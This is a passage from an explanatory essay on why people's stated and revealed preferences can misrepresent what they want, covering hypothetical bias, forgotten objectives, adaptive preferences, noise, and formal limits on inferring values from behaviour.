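Most of the apparent disagreement between 3 and 1.35 comes from comparing an average with a median. Murphy and colleagues' average was 2.60, close to List and Gallet's. Their 83 ratios ran from 0.76 to 25.08, and a few very large ones pulled the average up. If five studies had ratios of 1, 1.2, 1.35, 1.5 and 8, the median would be 1.35 and the average 2.61, even though four of the five ratios were 1.5 or less. A typical study therefore finds that people overstate by about 35% or 40%, and a few find a much larger overstatement.

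Murphy and colleagues were also stricter about which studies to include. They left out studies that used different methods to get the stated and real values, because the change in method could have caused the difference. They also left out studies of how much people would accept to give something up. List and Gallet's data included eight such comparisons, and two of them, both from the same study, were at least 17 times the average of the rest.

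Atozou and colleagues' lower average partly reflects studies that tried to correct the bias. The average was 2.52 and the median 1.58 without a correction, compared with 1.42 and 1.08 with one. Schmidt and Bijmolt's figure of 21% is harder to explain. They studied only consumer goods, but Atozou and colleagues found almost the same median for private goods (1.41) as for public ones (1.39). Part of the reason may be that Schmidt and Bijmolt used a kind of ratio that researchers usually average on a logarithmic scale, which gives extreme values less influence.

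The bias seems to grow with the amount of money. Murphy and colleagues' model predicts almost no bias when people say they would pay $10, a ratio of 1.5 at $21.50, and a ratio of 2 at $32.50. Schmidt and Bijmolt also found more bias for expensive products, and suggest that people answering a hypothetical question can ignore what they can afford. Some of the pattern in Murphy and colleagues' results may be a side effect of how they measured it, because a study in which people happened to overstate by a lot would have both a high stated value and a high ratio.

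### Survey designs that reduce the bias

Murphy and colleagues found less bias when surveys asked people to choose, for instance by saying yes or no to a price, than when surveys asked them to state an amount. They suggest that choosing makes people think about alternatives. Schmidt and Bijmolt seem to have found the opposite. In their data, indirect methods overstated what people would really pay by about 10 percentage points more than direct questions did. These methods, which many market researchers prefer, infer what people would pay from their choices among products that differ in price and other features.

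The two findings are easier to reconcile than they look, because Murphy and colleagues counted a yes-or-no question about a price as a choice, while Schmidt and Bijmolt counted it as a direct question. Both results are consistent with a simple yes-or-no question working fairly well. But other disagreements remain. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when the same people gave both the stated and the real values, and Schmidt and Bijmolt found more.

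Researchers can also try to correct the answers. In a "cheap talk" script, they tell respondents before the questions that people tend to overstate what they would pay, and ask them to answer as if the money were real. They can ask respondents afterwards how sure they are and adjust for uncertain answers. They can also remind respondents of their budgets, ask them to swear to tell the truth, or tell them that the survey may affect a real decision.

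The evidence for cheap talk scripts is mixed. *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments* (Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, 2025) reviews 172 articles that published their scripts. Only 10% of the scripts described the bias and explained why it happens and why it matters, as the original script did. Of the twelve articles that tested whether the script worked, three found that it did and four had mixed results.

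Even a positive result can be hard to interpret. In one of the three successful studies, the half of participants who saw a script before choosing between chicken and beef products were willing to pay less for many of the features. But telling people that they overstate what they would pay will probably lower their answers, whether or not they were exaggerating. Checking whether the lower answers are more accurate requires comparing them with real purchases. In a study of apples that made this comparison, the script lowered the stated values, but the drop was significant for only one feature and didn't remove the bias.

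Real payments aren't a perfect standard either. Murphy and colleagues assume that they measure what a good is really worth to people, which is reasonable for a pint of strawberries. But someone who values a public good, such as a park, at £20 may pay nothing and hope that others will pay for it. If she said in a survey that she would give £20, her answer would look exaggerated even though it fairly stated what the park is worth to her.

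### Objectives that people forget

People can also leave out much of what matters to them, even when they are honest and have every reason to answer carefully. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list everything relevant to an important decision. They then showed the students a master list of about 30 objectives and asked them to tick the ones that mattered to them, then match their own lists to the objectives they had ticked.

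| | Choosing a business school | Choosing a business school (second group) | Choosing a summer internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives ticked, on average | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Already on the student's own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognised only on the master list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

The students had missed slightly more than half of the objectives they ticked. Students in the first group had also written an average of 1.8 objectives that matched nothing on the master list. Counting these, they had missed about half of their objectives.

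Some of the objectives they missed were important to them. The second group ranked their ten most important objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. For 35% of them, the top objective was one they had left out. The internship students were making the decision at the time and had a week to think before they wrote their lists. They still rated the objectives they had missed 6.8 on average on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 7.4 for those they had listed.

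People given a long list may tick anything that sounds sensible. To guard against careless ratings, Bond and colleagues included an objective that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees, and it scored only 2.9. But this objective wasn't on the master list, so its low score doesn't show that students ticked carefully. If people make up preferences when asked, the list may also have created some of the objectives it was supposed to reveal.

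When people forget an objective, their values don't change, but some of those values are missing from their answer and may be missing from their choice as well. A student who forgot that she wanted to live near her family might say she prefers the wrong internship and also choose it, so an observer would see no conflict between her statement and her choice. The experiments don't show how often this happens, because Bond and colleagues didn't test whether the longer lists changed anyone's decision.

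In later experiments, Bond and colleagues found that people listed more objectives when they saw the names of broad categories, or when someone challenged them to do better and warned them that important objectives were missing. The additional objectives were of similar quality. Giving people a few sample objectives helped less. The researchers found that people omitted objectives because they didn't think broadly enough about the range of objectives or deeply enough about each part of it.

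### Adapting to what is available

People sometimes stop wanting things because they can't have them, often without realising that this is the reason. The philosopher Jon Elster called the results adaptive preferences in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, named after Aesop's fable about a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. These preferences are hard to detect because the person is sincere and chooses accordingly. Harsanyi's "spurious" preferences, which people acquire by deceiving themselves, are similar.

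Suppose Amina wants to be a doctor, but the medical schools in her country don't admit women. She becomes a nurse, and after some years she says that she would rather be a nurse anyway. Her beliefs may have changed, like the fox's, so that she now thinks, perhaps mistakenly, that doctors lead miserable lives. Or she may know exactly what doctors' lives are like but no longer care about their independence. In that case her values have changed, and more information about doctors needn't change them back.

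Kuran thinks that social pressure can also change people's private preferences. According to The New Republic, he argues that holding a view everyone else finds offensive or stupid is distressing, so dissenters may come to agree with what they take to be public opinion. He cites evidence that Hindu ideology led many members of India's lowest castes to accept their treatment as fair. An anonymous survey might reveal views that people hide from their neighbours, but it wouldn't reveal what those lower-caste members would have wanted under other conditions. It is also hard to tell from historical evidence how many people accepted the system and how many kept quiet.

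Adapting can also be reasonable. A runner who loses the use of her legs may take up wheelchair basketball and come to love it, and there is little reason to think she is fooling herself and truly prefers running. Elster allowed for cases like this by distinguishing adaptation that happens without a person's awareness from a deliberate effort to want what one can have. But the runner's preference can be her own even if she never planned to love basketball. She could know exactly how she came to love it and be glad that she did.

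Opening the medical schools to women would be a better test of Amina's preference. Elster noted that preferences which have adapted to a person's options tend to change back when the options do, while people usually keep what they have learned. If Amina applies as soon as she can, her preference for nursing probably depended on having no alternative. If she stays a nurse, she may have learned that nursing suits her, or she may have spent so long talking herself out of medicine that the old wish no longer returns.

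### Choices that go against intentions

Jack says he wants to quit smoking, and then he smokes. Economists call this an intention-action gap. His statement is probably a better guide to what he wants than his smoking is. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of the gap, someone who believes life is priceless but doesn't wear a seatbelt.

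A driver's failure to wear a seat belt can be a misleading guide to how much he values his life. Suppose fastening the belt takes a few seconds, which are worth a penny to him, and lowers his risk of dying on the trip by 1 in 10 million. If he leaves it off, taking that choice at face value implies that he values his life at less than £100,000. It is much more likely that he forgot, or that he couldn't be bothered and would regret it if he thought about it.

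Forgetting and weak self-control need different remedies. A warning chime may be enough for a driver who forgot, but reminding Jack that he wants to quit won't get rid of his craving. One way to identify weak self-control is to let people choose in advance. Someone who just enjoys smoking would have no reason to keep cigarettes out of the house, so if Jack keeps them out, his later smoking is poor evidence of what he wants overall.

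Abdel Haq and colleagues argue that choices aren't automatically better evidence than statements. Economists often estimate the value of a longer life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. But the people who take these jobs may care less about danger than most people do, and they have to judge small differences in the risk of death, which people do badly. The jobs also differ in other ways that affect pay.

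In another approach, about 3,000 Americans read pairs of life stories and said which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories varied in income, age at death and other features. This method avoids some of the problems with choices because participants didn't have to resist a temptation or judge a probability, but it relies on hypothetical answers. The study wasn't designed to measure how often people's everyday choices go against their intentions.

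### Answers that change from one day to the next

People sometimes give misleading answers for no particular reason. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, such as how many dependent children they had, how long they had waited and how many years of life they would gain. Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 comparisons over about two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, in a different order and layout each time.

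The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their own most common answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and much less consistent when the features were evenly split.

These participants saw each comparison six to ten times. Someone who tossed a coin every time would depart from their own most common answer only about 34% to 38% of the time, so the 20% rate on the hardest comparisons is more than half of what guessing would produce. The rate among the public may be higher, since more than 800 other people passed the attention checks but completed fewer than three sessions, and those who stayed may have been more careful.

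Not all of the changes were random. Keswani and colleagues used each person's answers from each session to model how that person decided, then compared the models across sessions. The further apart the sessions were, the less the models agreed, although the relationship was weak. If the changes were pure noise, models from sessions a week apart would differ no more than models from sessions a day apart.

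Some people also relied on fewer features as the study went on. They may have been working out what mattered most to them or getting tired, and their answers alone don't show which. Keswani and colleagues point out that the difference matters when training an AI system on the answers, because the system should follow a considered change of mind but ignore the effects of fatigue.

Random errors can also bias a survey's results by making opinion look more divided than it is, even if each person is equally likely to err in either direction. Suppose 90% of people prefer patient A to patient B, and everyone gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The survey will show 82% for A: 81% who prefer A and say so, and 1% who prefer B but say A by mistake.

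### Which of the two is wrong

When people say one thing and do another, the difference alone doesn't show which is misleading about what they want. The Saudi men's anonymous answers were apparently honest, and some of their choices reflected a mistaken fear of disapproval. Someone who says in a survey that she would pay £50 for a cleaner river and then pays £20 has probably overstated its value to her, unless she is leaving others to pay. Jack's statement is more reliable than what he does when he has a craving.

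A person's statement and choice can agree even when both differ from what the person wants. Amina says she prefers nursing and works as a nurse, but that doesn't prove she prefers it. A student who has forgotten an objective may leave it out of both her answer and her decision. People who are wrong about the facts, like Ron with his pneumonia drugs, can also say and choose the same wrong thing.

To find out why a person's statement departs from what they want, a researcher has to test for particular causes, since removing one can leave the others in place. For example, anonymity won't remind people of an objective they forgot, and making a smoker pay for his cigarettes won't show whether he wants to quit.

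| Cause | Part it distorts | Usual direction of error | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social pressure | Public statements, and choices that other people can see | Towards what the person thinks others approve of | Ask anonymously or use a list experiment, then correct beliefs about what others think |
| Nothing at stake | The weight a person gives to cost | Upwards, typically by about 35% to 40% | Have some people pay real money |
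| Forgotten objectives | Which values enter the answer, and perhaps the choice | Towards whatever comes to mind most easily | Show a list of possible objectives |
| Adaptation | Values, or beliefs about things out of reach | Against options the person can't have | Make the option available |
| Weak self-control | The choice | Towards the immediate reward | Offer the choice in advance |
| Noise | Single answers | Either way for one person, and towards an even split for a group | Repeat the question on different days |

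## Whether values, beliefs and mistakes can be told apart from outside

Every test for misleading statements relies on an assumption. For example, Jack's keeping cigarettes out of the house is evidence of weak self-control only if his plans are a better guide to what he values than his cravings are. Without any assumptions, an observer has to infer a person's values, beliefs and mistakes together from behavior alone. Formal results show that this is impossible, no matter how much of the person's behavior the observer sees.

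### A bet on the weather

Suppose Hana can have £100 if it rains on Saturday or £100 if it stays dry, and she doesn't mind which. She may think the chance of rain is 0.5 and value money equally in either weather. Or she may think the chance is only 0.25 and value money three times as much on a wet day, perhaps because she runs a market stall and sells almost nothing in the rain. She would still be indifferent, since 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1.

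Offering her more bets doesn't help. In the middle column below, a pound is worth 1 to her whatever the weather. In the right-hand column, it is worth 2 in the rain and 2/3 when it is dry.

| Offer | Belief in rain 0.5, equal values | Belief in rain 0.25, money worth three times as much in rain |
|---|---|---|
| £100 if it rains | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.25 × 200 = 50 |
| £100 if it stays dry | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.75 × 66.7 = 50 |
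| £60 either way | 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 60 = 60 | 0.25 × 120 + 0.75 × 40 = 60 |

The totals match for every possible bet, because a prize counts only through its probability multiplied by its value. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general recipe. To replace a person's beliefs p with any other beliefs q, multiply the value of each prize in state s by p(s)/q(s):

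Σ p(s) × u(prize in s) = Σ q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(prize in s)

The q's cancel, so the person ranks every bet as before. The method works as long as both sets of beliefs give every state a nonzero probability.

The two explanations predict the same bets but imply different informed preferences for Hana. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.5. If she values money equally whatever the weather, her belief about rain is already correct and she would stay indifferent. If she values money more in the rain, she has underestimated the chance of rain and would prefer the rain bet once she learned the true chance.

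The problem undermines a common conclusion from a theorem by the American statistician Leonard Savage, that bets reveal beliefs. In 1954 Savage proved that anyone whose choices among bets satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility with one particular set of probabilities. But the probabilities are unique only if a prize is worth the same in every state of the world, an assumption called state-independent utility. Savage's axioms can't establish that assumption, because they apply to choices, and Hana's choices satisfy them under either explanation.

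Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind examined the problem in 1983, as did Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane in 1990. An example from the later paper, which Baccelli adapts, shows that even the choice of currency can change the probability an observer infers from someone's preferences. Suppose a crown is worth one mark if some event happens and half a mark if it doesn't. A trader is indifferent between winning a crown if it happens and winning a crown if it doesn't. An observer who assumes that a crown is always worth the same to her will conclude that she gives the event a probability of 1/2. But a mark buys one crown if the event happens and two if it doesn't, so she would rather win a mark if it doesn't. An observer who assumes that a mark is always worth the same to her will conclude that her probability is 1/3.

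Karni, Schmeidler and Vind proposed separating values from beliefs by using people's preferences in hypothetical situations where the chances are given. Suppose Hana says she would prefer the rain bet if the chance of rain were exactly one half. Then money must be worth more to her in the rain. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler accept that many sets of probabilities can fit the same choices and offer an economic reason for selecting one of them. Economists can use that set as a convention, but Hana's own estimate of the chance of rain might still be different.

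An observer can also separate values from beliefs by using events that people can influence. Suppose Hana is going to take a driving test. A £100 prize for passing gives her a reason to practise more, and the same prize for failing gives her a reason to practise less. If the prize for passing has the larger effect on how much she practises, and an hour's practice changes her chances by the same amount in both cases, then money is worth more to her if she passes than if she fails. The observer can work this out without knowing how likely she thinks she is to pass.

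According to Baccelli, specialists usually hold that choices can reveal beliefs only in cases like this. He argues that they sometimes can in other cases, if the person doesn't follow expected-utility theory. But he doesn't think this makes the problem less embarrassing for economists who want to rely on choices alone.

### Goals pursued in reverse

Hana made no mistakes in either explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer who also has to allow for mistakes faces a much wider range of possible explanations. This result led Armstrong to base his own proposal on people's mental comparisons.

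Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as two parts. A reward function, R, gives the value of each action in each situation. A planner, p, turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's good reasoning and biases. An observer who sees behaviour π has to find a planner and a reward function for which p(R) = π.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function. To prove this, it is enough to take a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour. The paper also assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so watching for longer can't help.

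At least four explanations fit Jack's smoking equally well:

| Jack's goal | How he acts on it |
|---|---|
| To do exactly what he does | Perfectly |
| To do the opposite of what he does | By always choosing what he wants least |
| None | By following fixed habits that serve no purpose |
| To quit smoking | Sensibly, except when a craving is too strong |

Choosing the wrong explanation could do a lot of harm. If Jack really wanted the opposite of everything he does, helping him would mean always thwarting him. Armstrong and Mindermann define a helper's regret as the difference between the best score it could have achieved by the person's reward function and the score it did achieve. They use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the helper does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible regret for some reward function that behaviour alone can't rule out.

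When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this would help, measuring the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces a planner and a reward function needs only a few more lines to produce the behaviour, since it just has to run the planner on the reward function. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The explanations in the top three rows of the table add almost nothing to a description of what Jack does, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.

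A sensible explanation probably has to be longer. For example, people will pay more for something after thinking about an irrelevant high number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would have to include how strong the effect is for each product. It would also have to settle disputed questions, such as whether choices like those in Allais's example are irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture.

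But even if the conjecture is wrong, simplicity can't pick out the right explanation. Any sensible explanation of Jack has a counterpart in which he has the opposite goals and always aims for the opposite of his goals. Turning one into the other takes two minus signs, so the two are almost equally simple. Someone could invent a programming language in which the right explanation had the shortest code, but they would first need to know which explanation was right.

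### Assumptions that restore an answer

People work out each other's goals all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because observation alone can't supply them. The theorem shows that an observer needs some such assumption, but some assumptions are more doubtful than others. Nobody seriously thinks Jack wants the opposite of everything he does, but people who agree about most of human behaviour can disagree about whether he wants to smoke or wants to quit and keeps failing.

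The strongest assumption is that people always choose what they want most, in which case Jack wants to smoke. A weaker one, common in AI research, is that they choose with random errors and make costly errors less often:

P(option) ∝ exp(β × value of the option)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and a higher β means fewer errors. If Jack smokes on 90% of evenings, the formula implies that he values smoking more than abstaining, by ln(0.9/0.1)/β, or about 2.2/β. The formula can explain an occasional lapse, but it can't describe someone who usually does what he would rather not do.

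Researchers have therefore added particular biases, such as impatience, to the planner and estimated them along with the person's goals. They can then infer that Jack wants to quit, if impatience is why he smokes. Researchers can also learn how people make mistakes from tasks where their goals are known, then assume that they make similar mistakes elsewhere.

Another possibility is to look at how the person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house of kings and tens. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and be relying on his confidence, which suggests that he has the tens. Calling is rational in both cases, even though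 her goals are opposite.

If Alice were a computer program, one could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when those chances are good or bad. But this works only if labels in the code such as "chance of winning" mean what they appear to mean. Doing the same with a human brain would require finding out what its activity represents. One could also watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, which would probably be enough in practice, but only because people already assume a great deal about how card players behave.

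### When people believe what they hope

Values and beliefs are harder to separate if one affects the other. In motivated reasoning, people lean towards believing what they would like to be true. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, models this by giving extra weight to possibilities that the person prefers. For two possibilities, A and B:

believed odds of A against B = odds justified by the evidence × f(U(A)) / f(U(B))

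U is how much the person would value each possibility, and f is any positive function that rises with U. Suppose the evidence gives an investor's shares a 50% chance of going up, so the odds are 1 to 1. If his hopes multiply the odds by 1.5, he will believe the chance is 60%. An observer who hears him say 60% won't know whether he has seen better evidence or is being hopeful.

Qiao was particularly interested in evidence that people can interpret in more than one way. In the experiment, each of two carts held an urn X and an urn Y, and every urn contained purple and orange balls. A computer picked a cart and an urn at random and showed the participant one ball from that urn. Participants knew what was in every urn but not which cart the computer had picked. They then estimated how likely it was that the ball came from an urn X.

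A purple ball might suggest X if it came from one cart and Y if it came from the other. Some people average over the two carts, and others go with whichever cart makes the ball they saw more likely. In an invented example, a participant sees a purple ball, and X and Y were equally likely beforehand. In cart 1, 30% of the balls in X and 80% of those in Y are purple. In cart 2, the figures are 70% and 30%.

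| Method | Belief in X with no stake | Belief in X if hope multiplies the odds by 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Averages over the carts | 48% | 54% |
| Picks the cart that fits best | 27% | 75% |

Someone who averages moves by 6 points, while someone who picks a cart moves by 48, because a little hope makes cart 2 seem to fit better than cart 1, and cart 2 favours X.

In one part of the real experiment, participants earned the same whichever urn the ball came from, and in another they earned more if it came from X. The larger payment raised their reported belief that the ball came from X by 1.7 percentage points on average. Qiao classified more than 60% of participants as averaging, and their reported belief rose by only 0.5 points. It rose by 8.4 points for the roughly 17% who picked the best-fitting cart.

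For most participants, asking about the urn gave a fairly clean measure of belief. But nobody had a personal attachment to urn X, so the experiment can't show how large the effect is for beliefs people care about more, such as beliefs about their own ability. The earlier research Qiao reviews is divided on whether people respond more to good news than to bad.

### Asking for probabilities

If Hana honestly said that the chance of rain was 25%, we would know which explanation of her bets was right. The economist Charles Manski has long argued that surveys should ask people for probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions. Suppose a survey asks people whether they will buy a car this year, and the 60% who say yes are those who think they are more likely than not to buy one. Even if everyone judges their chances correctly, the share who buy a car could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. It would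 be close to 30% if those who said yes were barely more likely than not to buy one and those who said no were certain not to.

Stated probabilities can also help researchers who don't take people's answers at face value. *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) uses them to identify people of the same type. One job-seeker might say she has a 90% chance of accepting any job she is offered, and another might say 90% if the pay is good and 10% if it isn't. Both may be exaggerating, but the second clearly cares more about pay.

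They apply the idea to the effect of poor health on whether older Americans work. Comparing healthy and ill people can be misleading, because those who fall ill may already have been less attached to work. In an invented example, people are either keen or reluctant to work, and poor health adds 10 percentage points to either group's chance of not working.

| | Out of work in good health | Out of work in poor health |
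|---|---|---|
| Keen | 5% | 15% |
| Reluctant | 25% | 35% |
| Everyone, if 80% of the healthy and 40% of the ill are keen | 9% | 27% |

The overall comparison suggests an effect of 18 points, but the true effect is 10. Researchers would find the true effect if they could sort people by how keen they were, and they may be able to do this using answers to earlier questions about work.

In 2016 a national survey asked some respondents how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good, and if it was poor. The 2018 survey recorded their health and whether they were working. Méango and colleagues studied respondents who were aged 50 to 65 and in the labour force in 2016. Taken at face value, the respondents' answers implied that poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by 24.2 percentage points. Their actual health and employment in 2018 implied an effect of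 15.8 points. But those in poor health in 2018 had already been more likely to be out of work in 2016 (15% against 7%), and they had given themselves a lower chance of working under every health scenario.

Comparing people who had given similar answers reduced the estimate to 13.8 points, plus or minus about 8. This can't be distinguished from the estimate based on choices alone, but the figure people had stated lies just outside the range. Respondents seem to have overestimated how much poor health would affect them.

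The method assumes that the traits behind people's answers also drive their choices, and that people with different traits give different answers. It would fail if someone with little taste for work felt obliged to answer like an enthusiast. Round answers are also a problem because they may sort people only into broad groups. Méango and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, such answers may barely narrow the range of possible effects. At least half of the respondents gave themselves a 100% chance of working if they were in good health, so only their answers about poor health could tell them apart.

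Even when it works, the method is better suited to predicting choices than to explaining them. Two people might give themselves a low chance of working if their health were poor, one because she would rather rest and the other because she wrongly thinks nobody would employ her. The method would treat them as the same type, although only the second has a false belief to correct.

### Three tests for mistakes

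Bernheim and Rangel's ranking leaves out suspect choices, so economists who use it need a way to detect them. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compare three methods. They call a choice improvable if an adviser who had the same information and aims as the person, but could always work out the best option, would choose differently. They avoid the word "mistake" because a shortcut that sometimes gives the wrong answer may still be worth the effort it saves.

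On their account, the best choice is the x that solves:

max u(F(y | x, I)), for x in X

X is the set of options and y stands for the consequences that the person cares about for their own sake. F gives the chances of those consequences if she chooses x and has information I, and u represents her values. A decision can go wrong in three ways:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
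| Characterisation | She thinks the options are Z instead of X, or that the chances are G instead of F | Tony thinks Pizza Vesuvio is closed, and Ron thinks drug B works better |
| Judgement | She pursues v instead of u | Someone gives her health less weight than her own values require |
| Optimisation | She doesn't find or choose the best option | A customer saves effort by looking at only three of the ten tariffs she knows about |

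Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone can prove a failure of judgement. Suppose an expert says that people who buy sugary drinks care too little about their health. The expert could show that the buyers underestimate the risk of disease or never think about it, but those are failures of characterisation rather than judgement. If a buyer knows all the consequences and still thinks the drink is worth it, the expert has no further facts with which to prove her wrong.

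The experiments tested whether two common patterns in choices about risk are errors. One is caution about small bets, and the other is the common ratio effect, which is related to the inconsistency in Allais's example. Offered $23 for certain or an 80% chance of $30, many people take the $23. When both chances are cut to a fifth, giving a 20% chance of $23 or a 16% chance of $30, more people take the riskier option. Expected-utility theory requires the same choice both times.

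Each choice also had a version without risk. For example, an 80% chance of $30 became a certain payment of 0.8 × $30. That is $24, so anyone who wanted more money should have taken it over $23. The main experiment had 999 subjects, and in the whole study more than 4,000 people made over 74,000 decisions.

To check understanding, the researchers asked subjects to fill in a table of the chances and prizes for each option, and counted a choice as suspect if the table was wrong. They also asked subjects to rate their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. In the third method, pattern matching, they checked whether a pattern in the risky tasks also appeared in the riskless tasks, where it must be an error. If it did, they treated it as an error in the risky tasks too.

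| | Took the safer option | Common ratio effect |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choices, table correct | 75% | 15 points |
| Risky choices, table wrong | 67% | 8 points |
| Risky choices, confidence of 50 or more | 78% | 19 points |
| Risky choices, confidence below 50 | 43% | −15 points |
| All risky choices | 76% | 17 points |
| Riskless twins | 64% | 14 points |

The methods disagree about whether the two patterns are errors. Both patterns are stronger among people who understood the options, so the check on understanding gives no reason to call them errors. They disappear when people lack confidence, which suggests that not showing them is the error. But they also appear in the riskless tasks, so they count as errors under pattern matching.

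### Why the tests disagree

Checking people's understanding seems the most reliable of the three methods, but it misses many mistakes. In the riskless tasks, where the researchers knew the right answer, about a quarter of the wrong choices came from subjects who had filled in the table correctly. Some may have distrusted their arithmetic, since they tended to avoid the option that needed a calculation. The check probably misses more in the risky tasks, which are harder. Adding questions might not help, because people care about different things. A question about a lottery's average payoff could catch an error by someone who relies on averages, but it would also cast doubt on the choices of someone who doesn't.

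Low confidence in a choice often has nothing to do with having chosen badly. Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 new subjects why they were not fully confident in their choices. For half of the risky choices, one of the top-rated reasons was that the chosen option was risky. Someone who picks an 80% chance of $30 may be quite sure it is the right choice for her but not confident of winning. The top-rated reasons included doubt about the quality of the decision for only 22% of the risky choices, compared with 52% of the riskless ones. A more precisely worded question about confidence raised the figure for risky choices to only 38%.

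These explanations are self-reports too, and the choice-blindness experiment is a reason to be wary of them. But if people can't reliably say why they lack confidence, that is also a reason not to treat low confidence as a sign of error.

Pattern matching failed mainly because many subjects thought that the riskless tasks involved risk. They took the "safer" option 71% of the time when their tables showed this misunderstanding and 53% of the time otherwise, close to the correct 50%. In another experiment, reminders that there was no risk almost eliminated both patterns from the riskless tasks but not from the risky ones. The patterns had matched because people applied their attitude to risk to an arithmetic problem, not because bad arithmetic had distorted their choices about risk.

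The economist Ryan Oprea had used pattern matching to argue that these patterns are errors. He replied to similar criticism that feedback on a quiz beforehand corrects such misunderstandings. But in the main experiment, subjects who made errors in the practice questions were more likely to misread the tasks later, despite receiving feedback.

Bernheim and colleagues suggest testing the methods on other kinds of choice and refining them. Researchers could use a survey to ask people specifically whether they doubt that they understood the options, and leave out only the choices where people report that doubt. Anyone who uses pattern matching should list the possible causes of the errors in the riskless tasks and check whether each would also affect choices about risk.

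It would still be hard to tell whether a refined test was accurate. The riskless tasks have right answers only because everyone accepts that the subjects want more money, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. We have no equally safe assumption about how much risk a person should be willing to take. The case for calling caution an error would be much stronger if people who clearly understood the riskless tasks still showed the same patterns, and if the cause of those patterns also affected choices about risk.

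## How far facts and causal understanding change what people want

Behaviour alone can't reveal a person's values, but researchers can change what someone believes and see whether their preference changes too. Ron would switch pneumonia drugs as soon as he learned the true cure rates. If most preferences are like his, what people say they want is weak evidence of what they would want if informed. If correct information changes little, most disagreements probably come from differences in values. Much of the evidence comes from politics, where people often have strong preferences about policies they know little about.

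### Predicting the views of a better-informed public

Political scientists use the term "enlightened preferences" for the views people would hold if they knew as much as the best-informed people like them. To estimate these views, researchers use a survey that asks for opinions, includes a short quiz about politics, and records each person's background, such as age, income and party. They then fit a model of this kind:

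support = a + b × knowledge + c × background + d × (knowledge × background)

The last term lets the relationship between knowledge and opinion differ between groups. Finally, they set everyone's knowledge to the top score, keep backgrounds unchanged, and average the predictions.

Suppose a city is considering a charge for driving into the centre. Quiz scores run from 0 to 1, and the figures are invented.

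| | Share of public | Average quiz score | Support at score 0 | Support at score 1 | Support now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower earners | 60% | 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 61% |
| Higher earners | 40% | 0.7 | 50% | 60% | 57% |
| Everyone | | | | | 59% |

With everyone at the top score, support would be 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 60% = 48%, so the majority would disappear.

Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied this approach to American election surveys from 1988 and 1992. He concluded that surveys often misrepresent the mix of views in a society, because people know little about politics on average and some groups know less than others.

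The political scientist Larry Bartels had used a similar method on six presidential elections. He estimated that full information would change an individual's chance of voting for a given candidate by about 10 percentage points on average. Many of these changes cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbents still did almost 5 points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost 2 points better. The 10-point figure is the relevant one for a model of individual preference, because it includes the individual errors that cancel out in the election result.

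A general quiz may also leave out the facts that matter to a particular policy. Someone can know which party controls Congress without knowing whether crime is rising. *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (Gilens, 2001) found that opinions differed by about 11 points between otherwise similar people who knew more and less about such policy-specific facts. General knowledge scores didn't adequately capture this effect.

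But these people were similar only in ways that the survey recorded. For example, two retired teachers might have the same income and party, while only one has a brother who went to prison. Because of him, she reads about crime, knows that it is falling, and opposes building more prisons. The model would use her views to predict what the other teacher would think if she knew the crime figures. That prediction could be wrong, because her opposition may come from her brother's imprisonment rather than from knowing the figures.

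A dispute about President George W. Bush's 2001 tax cuts shows how much the choice of model can matter. Bartels found that better-informed people viewed the cuts more negatively, and attributed the strong support for them to "simple ignorance". Other researchers reanalysed the same survey and found that better-informed Republicans and conservatives were more likely to support the cuts, with support over 96% among the best-informed Republicans.

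Knowledge may have helped people on both sides see which policy fit their values, in which case better information would increase disagreement. But well-informed Republicans are also more likely to know what their party's leaders think, and may simply have agreed with them.

### Giving people the facts

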